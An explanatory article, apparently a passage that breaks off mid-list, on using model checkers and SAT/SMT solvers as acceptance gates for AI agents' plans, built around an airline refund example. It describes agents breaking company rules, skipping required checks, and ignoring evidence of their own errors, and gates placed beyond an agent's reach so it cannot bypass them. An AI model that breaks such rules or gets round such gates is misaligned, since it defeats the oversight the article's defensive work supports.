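# Formal verification of AI-generated plans: model checkers and SAT/SMT solvers as acceptance gates

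## Plans, specifications and acceptance gates

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets an exact description of how it should behave. Engineers developed it for chips, protocols and software in which mistakes have serious consequences. In the last few years researchers have begun to apply it to the output of AI systems, particularly the plans of AI agents, which are language models that act on the world by calling software tools, usually in many steps. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, found 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on how to specify, verify and enforce the behaviour of such agents.

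An acceptance gate is an exact check that an AI-generated proposal must pass before it takes effect. The checker may be a model checker, which explores every state a system can reach, or a SAT or SMT solver, which decides whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true.

### An airline booking

A passenger writes to an airline's agent: "cancel my booking and refund me". This example is adapted from *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that checks agents' plans. The airline has two rules. Rule 1 requires the agent to check, before cancelling, whether the passenger has already flown any part of the booking. Rule 2 allows the agent to cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The agent can call tools that look up a reservation, report whether any of its flights has already flown, compute the hours between two times, cancel, and refund.

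A plan is the actions an AI system proposes to take, in order, possibly with branches. Suppose the agent proposes this one:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Compute the hours since the passenger booked.
3. If the answer is more than 24, stop and tell the passenger that the rules do not allow a cancellation.
4. Otherwise, cancel the reservation.
5. Refund the fare to the passenger's card.

It reads well but is wrong, because it doesn't check whether the flight has already been flown. Someone who books at 7 a.m., flies at 10 a.m. and asks the agent to cancel at 6 p.m. travels for free. The booking software would not prevent this, because in the setting He and colleagues describe, the cancellation tool cancels any reservation it receives without enforcing the airline's policy.

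A specification is a statement in a formal language of what a plan must or must not do. He and colleagues write theirs as formulas about the trace, the record of every tool call in a run with its inputs and its result. Rule 1 becomes, in slightly simplified notation:

$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\;\; \exists c' \in \text{NoFlown}:\; c' \prec c \;\wedge\; c'.\text{id} = c.\text{id} \;\wedge\; c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

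For every call $c$ that cancels a reservation, there must be an earlier call $c'$ to the flown-status tool, for the same reservation, which returned the answer that no flight has flown. This formula is stricter than the English sentence. An agent that ran the check, learned that the passenger had flown and cancelled anyway would satisfy the English sentence but violate the formula. Many useful rules constrain the order of events in this way. In an interview, Werner Vogels (2026), *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI*, Cook, who works on automated reasoning at Amazon, says that the definition of good and bad behaviour for an agent is a specification, and often a temporal one.

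The checker also needs a model of the world, a formal description of the possible states and of what each action changes. For the booking, a state might hold the hours since purchase, whether the passenger has flown, and whether the reservation is active or cancelled. He et al. describe each tool's effect with a tool contract, which states what must hold before the agent calls the tool and what the tool guarantees afterwards. The checker examines a plan using only the model, without consulting the airline's database.

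The checker takes the plan, specification and model, and accepts or rejects the plan. When it rejects a plan, it can often return a counterexample, a concrete case in which the plan breaks the rule. For the plan above, that might be a booking eleven hours old with one flight already flown. A gate can check a whole plan before the first tool call, or check each call as the agent attempts it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) already offers a new service of the second kind in preview. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), the service denies an agent all tools by default, checks each call against policies the customer has approved, and runs outside the agent's own software, so the agent cannot edit or bypass it.

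### Rules and wishes

The airline may also have soft preferences, such as having the agent take few steps or refund the passenger's card rather than issue a voucher. These preferences make one acceptable plan better than another, and the airline can trade them against each other. Rules 1 and 2 are hard constraints, which no accepted plan may break.

The distinction matters because wishes and rules can conflict. The faulty plan makes four tool calls and the corrected plan makes five, so a score that ranks candidate plans and rewards brevity would put the faulty plan first. The designer could subtract points for a missing flown check, but a plan that saved enough steps elsewhere would make up the points. If the penalty were too large for anything to outweigh, it would be a hard constraint.

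People have to decide which requirements are hard constraints and which are not, and they will not always agree. In December 2026 Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, described an agent that rebooks a family of four after a cancelled flight and must put them all on the same plane. He also listed "other small things", including seating preferences and the transfer of paid bags. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, objected that these are not small to frequent travellers, such as a passenger who has paid for extra legroom and loses it. But if an airline made all of them hard constraints, then on a busy day there might be no available flight that satisfies them all, and the gate would reject every plan the agent could offer.

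### Why an agent needs a gate

The usual argument is that if each step of a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $N$ steps succeed with probability $p^N$. At 99.9% per step, a 1,000-step task succeeds about 37% of the time ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). Garman used this calculation to introduce Greenlight. ITWeb quotes the figure as "about a 35% success rate", while Goldstuck reports the same passage with the correct 37% and states the assumption of independence. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that at 99% per step, the probability of success falls below one half after 69 steps.

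Errors also add up in short tasks, because businesses repeat them. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, a five-step task succeeds about 99.5% of the time. Shawn Bice of AWS, speaking to the Czech magazine Computertrends (*AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*), gave the hypothetical example of an airline that handles 100,000 booking changes a day. At that volume, a 0.5% failure rate means about 500 botched changes daily.

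The formula assumes that steps are independent, though, and real agents depart from that assumption. Wang and colleagues treat $p^N$ as "only a baseline", since an agent can recover from a mistake and one mistake can make the next more likely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls the formula "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models and found results both below and above the formula's predictions. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula predicts 33%. Averaged over all ten models, success fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula applied to those averages would give roughly 34%. Garman's number is therefore best taken as an illustration, and the case for a gate does not depend on its being exact.

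In a test by He and colleagues, four models from 2025 and 2026 attempted 50 airline tasks with the policy in their instructions but nothing to enforce it. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four, completed 64% of the tasks, but only 52% without breaking a rule. GPT-5.4-mini completed 48%, and 34% without breaking a rule. Dantas and colleagues call the lower figure the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes both correctly and within the rules.

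A gate can expose some wrong steps before they take effect, though it does not make an agent's next step more likely to be right. Agents are poor at catching such steps themselves. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They also did a toy calculation with invented numbers, in which an agent has a 3% chance per step of falling into error and, once there, a 5% chance per step of failing for good. If the agent cannot recover from error, about one run in ten avoids permanent failure for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of noticing and recovering, about six in ten do. A gate could help agents recover, because a blocked cancellation alerts the agent to a mistake while it is still reversible.

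### Sound and complete

A gate can fail by accepting a plan that breaks the rules (false acceptance) or by rejecting an acceptable one (false rejection). Bertrand Meyer, a software engineer writing in Communications of the ACM, calls an analysis sound if it rejects all violations and complete if it accepts everything desirable. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects every plan never accepts a bad one, but such a gate also blocks every good plan.

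A checker usually cannot be both sound and complete. Meyer cites Rice's theorem, which rules this out for the interesting properties of programs in general. The theorem does not rule it out for a plan with no loops and a model with finitely many states, because a checker can in principle go through every possible run. Designers sometimes accept false rejections to keep plans this simple. Meyer and colleagues reject any plan whose steps loop back on themselves, so a harmless instruction to return to the refund step until the payment system responds would fail their check, even if it followed the airline's rules.

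Meyer holds that if a tool must give up either soundness or completeness, it should give up completeness, because a false alarm does less damage than a missed violation. But Meyer adds that false alarms make tools fail in practice, because people stop paying attention to them. An airline's staff, for example, might switch off a gate that rejects too many legitimate refunds.

Both words also depend on what counts as a violation. The fuller cancellation policy in the paper by He and colleagues allows a cancellation after 24 hours if the passenger has a business-class ticket, or has insurance and cancels because of illness or weather. A gate that enforces Rule 2 as stated will reject a business-class passenger's cancellation three days after booking. That rejection is correct under the gate's specification but false under the fuller policy.

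### Testing and proving

Testing could miss the fault in the five-step plan. Suppose that one request in 10,000 comes from someone who has booked and flown within the same 24 hours. A thousand randomly chosen test requests would include no such passenger about 90% of the time ($0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$), and the plan would pass. At 100,000 requests a day, it would then go wrong about ten times daily. A tester who thought of same-day travel would catch the fault at once, but testing depends on somebody thinking of the case, or on luck.

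A proof treats the details of the booking as unknowns. The checker searches for any combination of hours and flown status that lets the plan reach the cancellation without a successful flown check. For the faulty plan, such a combination exists, and the checker can produce it. Once the agent has inserted the check, no such combination exists for any booking that the model can represent, including those nobody thought of. Bice noted that the proof covers only the policies and the system that the organisation has specified and modelled.

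### What a guarantee rests on

Any guarantee that a formally verified plan is safe depends on the specification, the model of the world and the checker all being correct. A fault in any of them can cause the gate to accept a harmful plan.

Rules 1 and 2 of the specification do not mention the size of the refund, so a plan that cancels correctly and then pays the passenger ten times the fare passes both. A separate rule from He and colleagues requires the refund amount to come from the reservation record, but somebody had to think of it and write it down.

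The model can fail even when the rules are right. If the airline's flight data lags by an hour, the flown-status tool will report "not flown" for a passenger who is already in the air, and the checker, which relies on the tool contract, will accept the cancellation. The formula for Rule 1 also requires only that the check come earlier, so a check at nine in the morning would permit a cancellation at six in the evening, even if the passenger flew in between. The formula protects the airline only if flown status doesn't change while the agent works. He and colleagues state that their proofs assume accurate tool contracts, and their system aborts a run when a tool's result contradicts its contract.

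The checker may have bugs, and so may the code that translates plans into its input or connects it to the tools. The checker may also fail to return an answer. Cook describes the underlying problem as "NP-complete if you're lucky" and undecidable otherwise, so some questions will exceed any time limit. A gate stays sound only if it rejects every plan for which the checker returns no answer.

Experience with older verified software suggests that bugs tend to lie outside what the proofs cover. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems (programs that run across many machines), and some of these bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results, according to the abstract that Jones (2017) posted to a system safety mailing list under the title *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Faria (2017), replying under the same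 title, reported that the bugs were in the specifications, the code connecting the verified part to the rest of the machine, and the supporting tools. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols after more than eight months of work that included a deliberate search for them.

Approaches to gating agents differ in where they put the gate and what they put in it. AWS's Greenlight checks each action as the agent attempts it, which requires no plan but may leave the agent stranded halfway through a task. He et al. propose verifying the whole plan before the first tool call, so that the agent has a safe route to the end before it starts. LLM+P, a 2023 system, has a classical planner write the plan instead of the language model. The resulting plans are sound, but the planner needs a simple model of the world. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit also from 2023, can have a language model judge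 each proposed action, which avoids the need to write formal rules but provides no proof.

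## How a model checker tests a plan

A model checker works on a Kripke structure $M = (S, I, R, L)$, which describes every situation that can arise while a plan runs. $S$ is the set of states, $I$ is the set of states in which a run can begin, the relation $R$ links each state to the states that can follow it, and the labelling $L$ lists the facts true in each state.

The airline agent's faulty plan produces a small structure. When the agent starts, the passenger may or may not have flown, and the booking may or may not be more than 24 hours old, so the structure has four initial states. From each, the agent looks up the reservation and computes the booking's age in hours. If the booking is old, the agent stops, and the run has four states (start, looked up, hours computed, stopped). If the booking is recent, the agent cancels and refunds it, and the run has five. The structure has 18 states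 in total, from two runs of four and two runs of five.

The labels *recent* and *flown* describe the booking. The labels *cancel* and *refund* mark the states the agent reaches by cancelling and refunding, and *checked* marks a state in which the flown-status tool has just returned that no flight has flown. None of the 18 states has the label *checked*, because the plan never calls that tool.

The model leaves out the fare, the passenger's name and the exact number of hours. *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem* (Clarke, Klieber and colleagues, 2012) describes model checking as a technique for systems with finitely many states or a finite-state abstraction. A count of hours has no upper limit, so the model replaces it with the one yes-or-no fact that Rule 2 depends on.

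### Rules about order

Most planning tools look only for an end state, such as "reservation cancelled", as the software newsletter Computer Things points out, while most model checkers also accept rules about sequences of states. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for such rules. An LTL formula is true or false at a given point in a run. It combines ordinary "and", "or" and "not" with four operators:

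- $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ ("next"): $\varphi$ is true in the next state.
- $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ ("eventually"): $\varphi$ is true now or in some later state.
- $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ ("always"): $\varphi$ is true now and in every later state.
- $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ ("until"): $\psi$ is true now or in some later state, and $\varphi$ is true in every state before that.

Rule 2, which allows cancellation only within 24 hours, becomes $\mathsf{G}(\text{cancel} \rightarrow \text{recent})$. A rule that every cancellation must lead to a refund becomes $\mathsf{G}(\text{cancel} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{refund})$.

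Rule 1 is "no cancellation until the flown check", and the obvious translation is $\neg\text{cancel}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{checked}$. This is too strict. "Until" requires the second event to happen, so the formula would fail a run in which the booking is three days old and the agent rightly stops without checking anything. The designer has to allow for runs that contain no cancellation at all:

$$(\neg\text{cancel}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{checked}) \;\vee\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{cancel}$$

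The labels here belong to a single reservation. If a passenger asks to cancel two reservations, the model needs separate labels for each, and the designer has to write the formula twice. He and colleagues use a version that covers every cancellation call at once.

Computer scientists first used LTL for concurrent programs, and its standard meaning assumes a run that never ends, whereas plans do end. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examine what the same formulas mean on a finite run, where some change a good deal. On an endless run, $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ requires $\varphi$ to come true again and again, but on a finite run it requires only that $\varphi$ be true in the last state. If a designer wrote it to make an agent report its progress repeatedly, a plan with a single report at the end would pass.

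"Next" also needs care, because the last state has no successor, so $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ is false there whatever $\varphi$ is. Suppose an airline wants no cancellation immediately after a refund and writes $\mathsf{G}(\text{refund} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\neg\text{cancel})$. Every plan that ends with a refund would break this rule. Writing $\neg\mathsf{X}\,\text{cancel}$ instead avoids the problem. Dantas and colleagues use the finite reading to define when an agent's plan is safe.

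A rule is often simpler to write looking backwards, as in "whenever the agent cancels, a successful check must have come earlier." De Giacomo et al. (2020) found in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that turning a backward-looking formula into a machine the checker can use also takes exponentially less computation. Designers get this saving only if they write the rule that way from the start, because converting a forward-looking formula takes a lot of computation.

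### The search for a bad run

A model checker looks for a run that breaks the rule, so it starts by negating the rule. The negation of Rule 1 is

$$\neg\text{checked}\;\mathsf{U}\;(\text{cancel} \wedge \neg\text{checked})$$

which is true of exactly those runs in which the agent cancels without an earlier successful check.

The checker then turns this formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads a run one state at a time and stores only what the rule depends on. Here the automaton has three conditions and starts in *waiting*. From there, it moves to *satisfied* if it reads a state labelled *checked*, or to *broken* if it reads one labelled *cancel*, and it stays in that condition for the rest of the run.

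Next the checker combines the automaton with the Kripke structure. Each state of the combination pairs a state of the plan with a condition of the automaton, so there are 18 × 3 = 54 conceivable pairs, but the checker builds a pair only when a run reaches it. It follows transitions from the four initial states and looks for a pair that contains *broken*. On the faulty plan it finds one after three steps:

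| Step | What the agent has just done | Labels | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | recent, flown | waiting |
| 1 | looked up the reservation | recent, flown | waiting |
| 2 | computed the hours | recent, flown | waiting |
| 3 | cancelled the reservation | recent, flown, cancel | broken |

This path is the counterexample. The search could also have returned the run for a recent booking that nobody had flown. That run violates the formula too, but its cancellation does no harm, so an engineer might wonder what was wrong. If the rule were instead about the outcome, $\mathsf{G}(\text{cancel} \rightarrow \neg\text{flown})$, the checker would return only the harmful case.

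With the flown check inserted, the structure has 19 states. The run for a recent, flown booking now ends with the agent stopping. In the run for a recent, unflown booking, the automaton reaches *satisfied* before the cancellation. No pair contains *broken*, so the checker accepts the plan.

SPIN, a widely used model checker, works in this way. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, 2000) describes how SPIN translates the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, which reads endless runs, and creates states only as the search reaches them. On an endless run, a violation may be something that never happens, so the search must also look for loops that the system can repeat forever. Rule 1 doesn't need this loop search, because once the agent has cancelled without a check, no later step can repair the run and the checker can stop.

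In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to robot programs written by a language model. They parsed each program into a tree, then used fixed rules for keywords to turn the tree into an automaton. Their model of the world lets any combination of sensor readings follow any other, so it includes every real sequence of readings but also impossible ones. In the airline case, such a model would let a passenger who had flown become one who hadn't, and the checker might reject a good plan as a result.

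### One run or many

Some plans don't need a model checker. If a plan is a fixed list of steps, and the model defines exactly what each step does from a known starting state, there is only one possible run. A program can simulate it once, checking that each action's preconditions hold and that the goal is true at the end. VAL, the best-known plan validator, does this for plans written in PDDL, the standard language of automated planning. VeriPlan, a 2025 planning tool, still gives flat lists of steps to a model checker to test them against LTL rules.

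The airline plan is different because the agent doesn't know the booking in advance and chooses its next steps based on what it learns. Four simulations would be enough to check this plan, one for each kind of booking, but the number needed can double with every yes-or-no answer the agent receives and can reach 1,024 after ten answers.

A model checker saves work when different runs reach the same state, because it explores that state only once. Suppose an agent asks ten yes-or-no questions. If it uses each answer immediately and never needs it again, runs that received different answers reach the same state, and there are only 21 states to explore. If it needs all ten answers at the end, no runs can merge, and there are 2,047 states.

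Uncertain effects also increase the number of possible runs. So far the refund has always worked in the model, and the faulty plan satisfies the rule that every cancellation leads to a refund. If the designer allows the refund call to fail, two states can follow it, one with the money returned and one without. The checker then finds a run of the same plan that breaks the same rule, ending with the booking cancelled and the passenger unpaid. The agent could retry the refund until it works, but this creates a run that never ends, in which the payment system never answers. The designer then has to assume that the system eventually answers, or limit the number of attempts and add a fallback for when they run out, such as handing the case to a human colleague.

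### State explosion

Each true/false variable in a model can double the number of states. Three facts about one booking (flown, recent, cancelled) allow eight combinations. A model of a task with ten bookings needs 30 such variables, which allow $2^{30}$ combinations, about 1.07 billion. This growth is known as state explosion.

In practice, the length of the rule affects search time much less than the size of the model does. Dantas and colleagues give the search time as $|M| \cdot 2^{O(|\varphi|)}$, where $|M|$ is the size of the model and $|\varphi|$ is the length of the formula that expresses the rule. Search time grows exponentially with the length of the formula and only linearly with the size of the model, but most rules are short and a model can have billions of states.

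One remedy is to represent sets of states by formulas instead of listing them. In the ten-booking model, the formula "no booking is cancelled" describes over a million states. Symbolic model checkers compute with such formulas, traditionally stored as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that encode true/false functions. These diagrams stay small for many systems but not all. Biere et al. (2003) identify their possible exponential growth as the method's main bottleneck, because memory then limits what a checker can handle.

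*Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* introduced bounded model checking in 1999. The method uses a SAT solver to search for a counterexample of at most $k$ steps. Finding none normally doesn't rule out a longer counterexample. In a plan without loops, however, the longest run has a known length, so a large enough $k$ covers every run. No run of the five-step plan makes more than four tool calls, so a bound of four is enough.

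### How likely is a violation?

An ordinary model checker reports whether any run breaks a rule. For some rules, one always can. Any payment system can fail, for example, so the airline wants to know how often that happens. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM use a probability for each transition to compute the chance that a run breaks the rule.

Suppose each refund attempt fails 2% of the time and the plan makes up to three attempts. An ordinary model checker returns the run in which all three fail. A probabilistic model checker calculates the probability of that run, $0.02^3$ or eight in a million, and the airline can decide whether that is acceptable. This figure assumes that failures are independent. If one outage blocks all three attempts, the true rate is closer to 2%.

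The probabilities for a language model are not documented, so they have to be estimated. Dantas and colleagues describe two systems that do this from an agent's behaviour. ProbGuard learns a table of transition probabilities from records of the agent's earlier runs, and AgentGuard updates its estimates while the agent works. Both systems' verdicts depend on the agent continuing to behave as it did when the system gathered its data.

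### NASA's early tests

The first serious trial of these methods on planning software took place at NASA. Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched in October 1998, carried the Remote Agent, an AI controller that made and executed its own plans. In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues used SPIN to check part of the Executive, the component that carries out plans. They spent some 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. The search took at most 20 seconds on models with 3,000 to 200,000 states. It led them to five errors, and the developers acknowledged that testing would probably have missed them.

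In one error, a background task compared two tables and, if they agreed, went to sleep until something changed. If a change arrived after the task had decided to sleep but before it slept, the task missed it. The developers learned of this error in 1997. In May 1999, the Remote Agent stopped issuing commands less than a day after it took control of the spacecraft. Two tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same pattern in a different part of the code, written after the 1997 check. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed it. Nicola Muscettola of the Remote Agent team told McHale, of Military & Aerospace Electronics, that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug.

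After the failure, Havelund's group tried to find the error over a weekend without help from the flight team. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others built a model from them. By Sunday the model checker had reported the deadlock. This is weaker evidence for automatic bug-finding than it appears, because members of the group recognised the pattern from 1997 and knew roughly where to look. The model checker proved that their suspicion was right. The case is strong evidence that testing can miss such errors, since this one depended on a rare coincidence of timing that thousands of runs on the ground had never produced.

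The Remote Agent work examined the software that executes plans, while *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (Smith, Holzmann and colleagues, 2005) examined the plans themselves. It used SPIN to check that every plan a planner could produce would have certain desirable properties. Engineers had previously tested a planner by generating around a hundred plans and reading them.

Havelund, Groce and colleagues (2009), in *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, automated the translation from planner to model checker. They illustrated the method with a small example of a planetary rover that can drill, recharge its battery and send data to an orbiting spacecraft. They gave SPIN the claim that no run ever sends data, so that any counterexample would be a plan that does. The first counterexample sent data before drilling, because the designers had forgotten to require that the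 data buffer be full. With that requirement added, SPIN found no counterexample, which meant that the rover had no way to achieve its goal. The battery started at 75 units and gained 25, but drilling used 70 and sending used 30, leaving nothing when the rules required a reserve of 10. With a starting charge of 85, SPIN produced a sensible plan. A final search found no plan that sent data without drilling first.

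The same paper reports a test on the planner that commanded Earth Observing 1, an imaging satellite. The designers worried that two activities might use the onboard data recorder at the same time. SPIN explored 10 million states in 11.6 minutes, then 2.5 billion in 2.6 days on one processor, or eight hours on eight processors. It found no violation, but it had not covered every state. Ten more true/false variables could multiply the work by about a thousand, which at the same speed would turn 2.6 days into seven years.

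Checking a planner's whole model is also difficult because the model includes sequences that lead nowhere, which no planner would choose. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties*, point out that a model checker can therefore return counterexamples that no sound planner would generate, and they restrict the search to runs that serve a goal. An acceptance gate avoids this problem because it examines one plan at a time, and the runs of a single plan are usually a tiny part of everything the model allows. But the gate has to repeat the check for every new plan, while NASA's engineers could check the planner once.

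### How large a plan can be

Dantas and colleagues report that published systems for verifying AI agents' plans handle 5 to 30 actions. They found no study that used model checking on tasks such as repairing large software projects, where a plan may contain hundreds of actions. The plans tested by He and colleagues, who use a program verifier rather than a model checker, are similar in size, with a median of 11 states, or 8 when the agent assembles them from ready-made parts.

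Dantas and colleagues attribute the limit to a state space that grows exponentially with the length of the plan. It does grow that way when each step adds a fact that later steps depend on, like the ten answers the agent had to remember. But a 300-step plan that tracks only three yes-or-no facts has at most 2,400 states, fewer than the smallest models in NASA's 1997 study took. The range of 5 to 30 therefore reflects what researchers have tried so far more than a boundary, and the number of facts a plan tracks is a better guide to difficulty than the number of steps.

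AgentProof, a tool in the survey, checks the fixed flowcharts that developers write to control agents. It takes under a second on charts of up to 5,000 nodes because it follows the arrows without tracking much data. It needs the chart in advance, so it can't check an agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

Another way to check longer plans is to check the pieces and join them. Under a theorem from Yang and colleagues, the whole plan obeys a rule if each piece obeys it and no join between two pieces creates a violation. But their condition on joins covers only the two states on either side, which is not enough for a rule that depends on history. Suppose the rule allows one refund per booking. Two pieces that each refund the same booking once both pass, and the step between them is harmless, yet the joined plan refunds the booking twice. For such rules, the checker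 has to include a record of what has already happened in the state, and that record has to pass from one piece to the next.

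## How SAT and SMT solvers test plans and programs

A model checker visits a plan's states one after another, whereas a solver works on a single formula that describes every run. If some choice of values makes the formula true, the formula is satisfiable, and the solver returns those values, called a satisfying assignment. Otherwise, the formula is unsatisfiable. A SAT solver handles formulas in which every unknown is true or false. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also handles unknowns such as amounts and times.

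To test a plan, an engineer writes a formula describing a case in which the plan breaks a rule, and gives it to the solver. If the formula is satisfiable, the plan is faulty and the satisfying assignment is a counterexample. If it is unsatisfiable, the model of the world contains no such case.

Together, the airline's two rules allow a cancellation only if hrs, the booking's age in hours, is at most 24 and no flight has flown. The faulty plan tests only the age. The query joins the plan's condition for cancelling to the negation of the rule:

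$$\text{hrs} \le 24 \;\wedge\; \neg(\text{hrs} \le 24 \wedge \neg\text{flown})$$

This is satisfiable, and the solver returns values such as hrs = 5 and flown = true. Once the agent has added the flown check, the plan cancels only if both conditions hold, and the query becomes:

$$\text{hrs} \le 24 \wedge \neg\text{flown} \;\wedge\; \neg(\text{hrs} \le 24 \wedge \neg\text{flown})$$

The second half contradicts the first, so no values satisfy both. This result covers every possible number of hours, whereas the model checker's version of the booking had to reduce the hours to a yes-or-no fact.

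A solver can choose any value that the formula leaves open. For the faulty plan it could also return hrs = −7, because the query doesn't rule out a booking made in the future. The contract for the hours tool has to exclude that. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a language model wrote constraints for a meeting that listed the days when people were free but not the days when they were busy, so the solver could have scheduled the meeting for Monday, when only one of the three people was available.

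Too many constraints are more dangerous than too few, because contradictory constraints make the gate accept every plan. If one contract guarantees that hrs is at least 0 and another, through a typo, guarantees that it is below 0, no values satisfy both, so every query is unsatisfiable. He et al. guard against this by also checking that each step of a plan is reachable, meaning that the facts known at that step are satisfiable before the negated rule is added.

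### How a SAT solver searches

A SAT solver takes its formula as a list of clauses. Each clause joins variables or their negations with "or", and all the clauses have to be true together. If *recent* stands for "at most 24 hours old", the query about the corrected plan becomes:

1. cancel (the run contains a cancellation)
2. ¬cancel ∨ recent (the plan cancels only recent bookings)
3. ¬cancel ∨ checked (the plan cancels only after a successful flown check)
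4. ¬checked ∨ ¬flown (the tool contract: a successful check means that nobody has flown)
5. ¬recent ∨ flown (the rule is broken)

Clause 1 makes *cancel* true. Clause 2 can then be satisfied only if *recent* is true, and clause 3 likewise makes *checked* true. Clause 4 then makes *flown* false, but clause 5 requires it to be true. The solver has reached a contradiction without guessing, so the formula is unsatisfiable. If the engineer deletes clause 3, which restores the query about the faulty plan, the same steps end in a satisfying assignment with *recent* and *flown* both true.

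This kind of deduction is called unit propagation: when every entry in a clause but one is false, the last must be true. On larger formulas propagation runs out, and the solver has to guess a value and continue. Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008), in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*, work through a small case. With the variables renamed, the clauses are:

1. b ∨ c ∨ ¬d
2. c ∨ ¬e
3. d ∨ e ∨ f
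4. ¬f ∨ ¬g
5. a ∨ ¬f ∨ ¬h
6. g ∨ h

Suppose the solver guesses that a, b and c are false, in that order. Clause 1 makes d false, clause 2 makes e false, clause 3 makes f true, clause 4 makes g false and clause 5 makes h false. Clause 6 now has no true literal.

An older solver would reverse its last guess and might run into the same dead end again later. A modern solver first works out what caused the conflict. Clause 6 failed because g and h were both false, and they were both false because f was true and a was false. The solver therefore adds a new clause, ¬f ∨ a. The clause doesn't mention b or c, so the solver drops both of those guesses, returns to the point where it had guessed only a, and continues with f forced to be false. The new clause rules out 64 of the 256 possible assignments to the eight variables. A clause based on the three guesses, a ∨ b ∨ c, would have ruled out only 32.

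Every learned clause follows from the original ones, so learning never removes a solution. If the solver reaches a conflict when it has no guesses left to undo, the formula is unsatisfiable.

Satisfiability is NP-complete, and in the worst case solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Practical formulas are usually much easier. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, an introduction by Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner, reports that modern SAT solvers can check formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables.

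### Adding arithmetic

Suppose the airline's agent has a more cautious plan, which cancels only within 20 hours of booking. This plan obeys the 24-hour rule, so the query $\text{hrs} \le 20 \wedge \neg(\text{hrs} \le 24)$ has no solution. A SAT solver cannot determine this because it does not reason about arithmetic.

An SMT solver first replaces each comparison with a true/false variable, say $p$ for "hrs ≤ 20" and $q$ for "hrs ≤ 24". Its SAT component solves $p \wedge \neg q$ and returns $p$ true and $q$ false. A theory solver, a separate procedure that handles only arithmetic, then looks for a number that is at most 20 and more than 24. There is none, so the SMT solver adds the clause $\neg p \vee q$, known as a theory lemma, and runs the SAT component again, which finds no satisfying assignment. The process always ends because the formula contains finitely many comparisons and so allows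 finitely many lemmas. Most SMT solvers run the theory solver on partial assignments during the search, which rules out contradictory branches earlier.

Rules about times often need only differences between two numbers, and for these the theory solver has a quick method. Take a flight that leaves at least 30 hours after the passenger books. Could the passenger cancel within 24 hours of booking and yet after departure? If $b$, $d$ and $c$ are the times of booking, departure and cancellation, such a case needs:

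$$b - d \le -30, \qquad d - c \le 0, \qquad c - b \le 24$$

Adding the inequalities cancels the left sides and leaves 0 ≤ −6, which is false. The solver finds such contradictions by representing each inequality as an arrow between two times, labeled with the inequality's number, and looking for a loop whose numbers add up to less than zero. For this flight, the 24-hour rule already excludes anyone who has flown, so the flown check is redundant.

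The theory solver must return an explanation for each conflict, according to the summary of the standard design in *An Effective Orchestral Approach to Satisfiability Modulo Prime Fields* (2026). An explanation is a subset of the current constraints that cannot all be true together, here the three inequalities. Shorter explanations are more useful because the lemmas made from them rule out more assignments.

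The engineer also has to choose the right theory. Binary search, a common way of finding an entry in a sorted list, computes a midpoint by adding two positions and halving the result. This is correct for ordinary whole numbers, but a standard integer in languages such as Java has 32 bits and can't exceed $2^{31} - 1$. If both positions are $2^{30}$, their sum wraps round to a negative number and the program reads outside the list. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* uses this bug to show why solvers need a theory of fixed-width numbers, known as bit-vectors, and reports that Microsoft found several overflow bugs in its own code by connecting the SMT solver Z3 to an existing analysis tool. Similarly, a proof over ordinary integers that a refund never exceeds the fare wouldn't cover cases where the total overflows.

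### What an unsatisfiable core is for

When a formula is unsatisfiable, many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that is unsatisfiable by itself. Suppose a passenger who booked 30 hours ago insists on cancelling, and the agent asks a solver for any plan that meets these requirements:

- A: the booking is 30 hours old.
- B: a cancellation requires a booking at most 24 hours old.
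- C: a cancellation requires a successful flown check.
- D: any refund goes to the original card.
- E: the run ends with the reservation cancelled.

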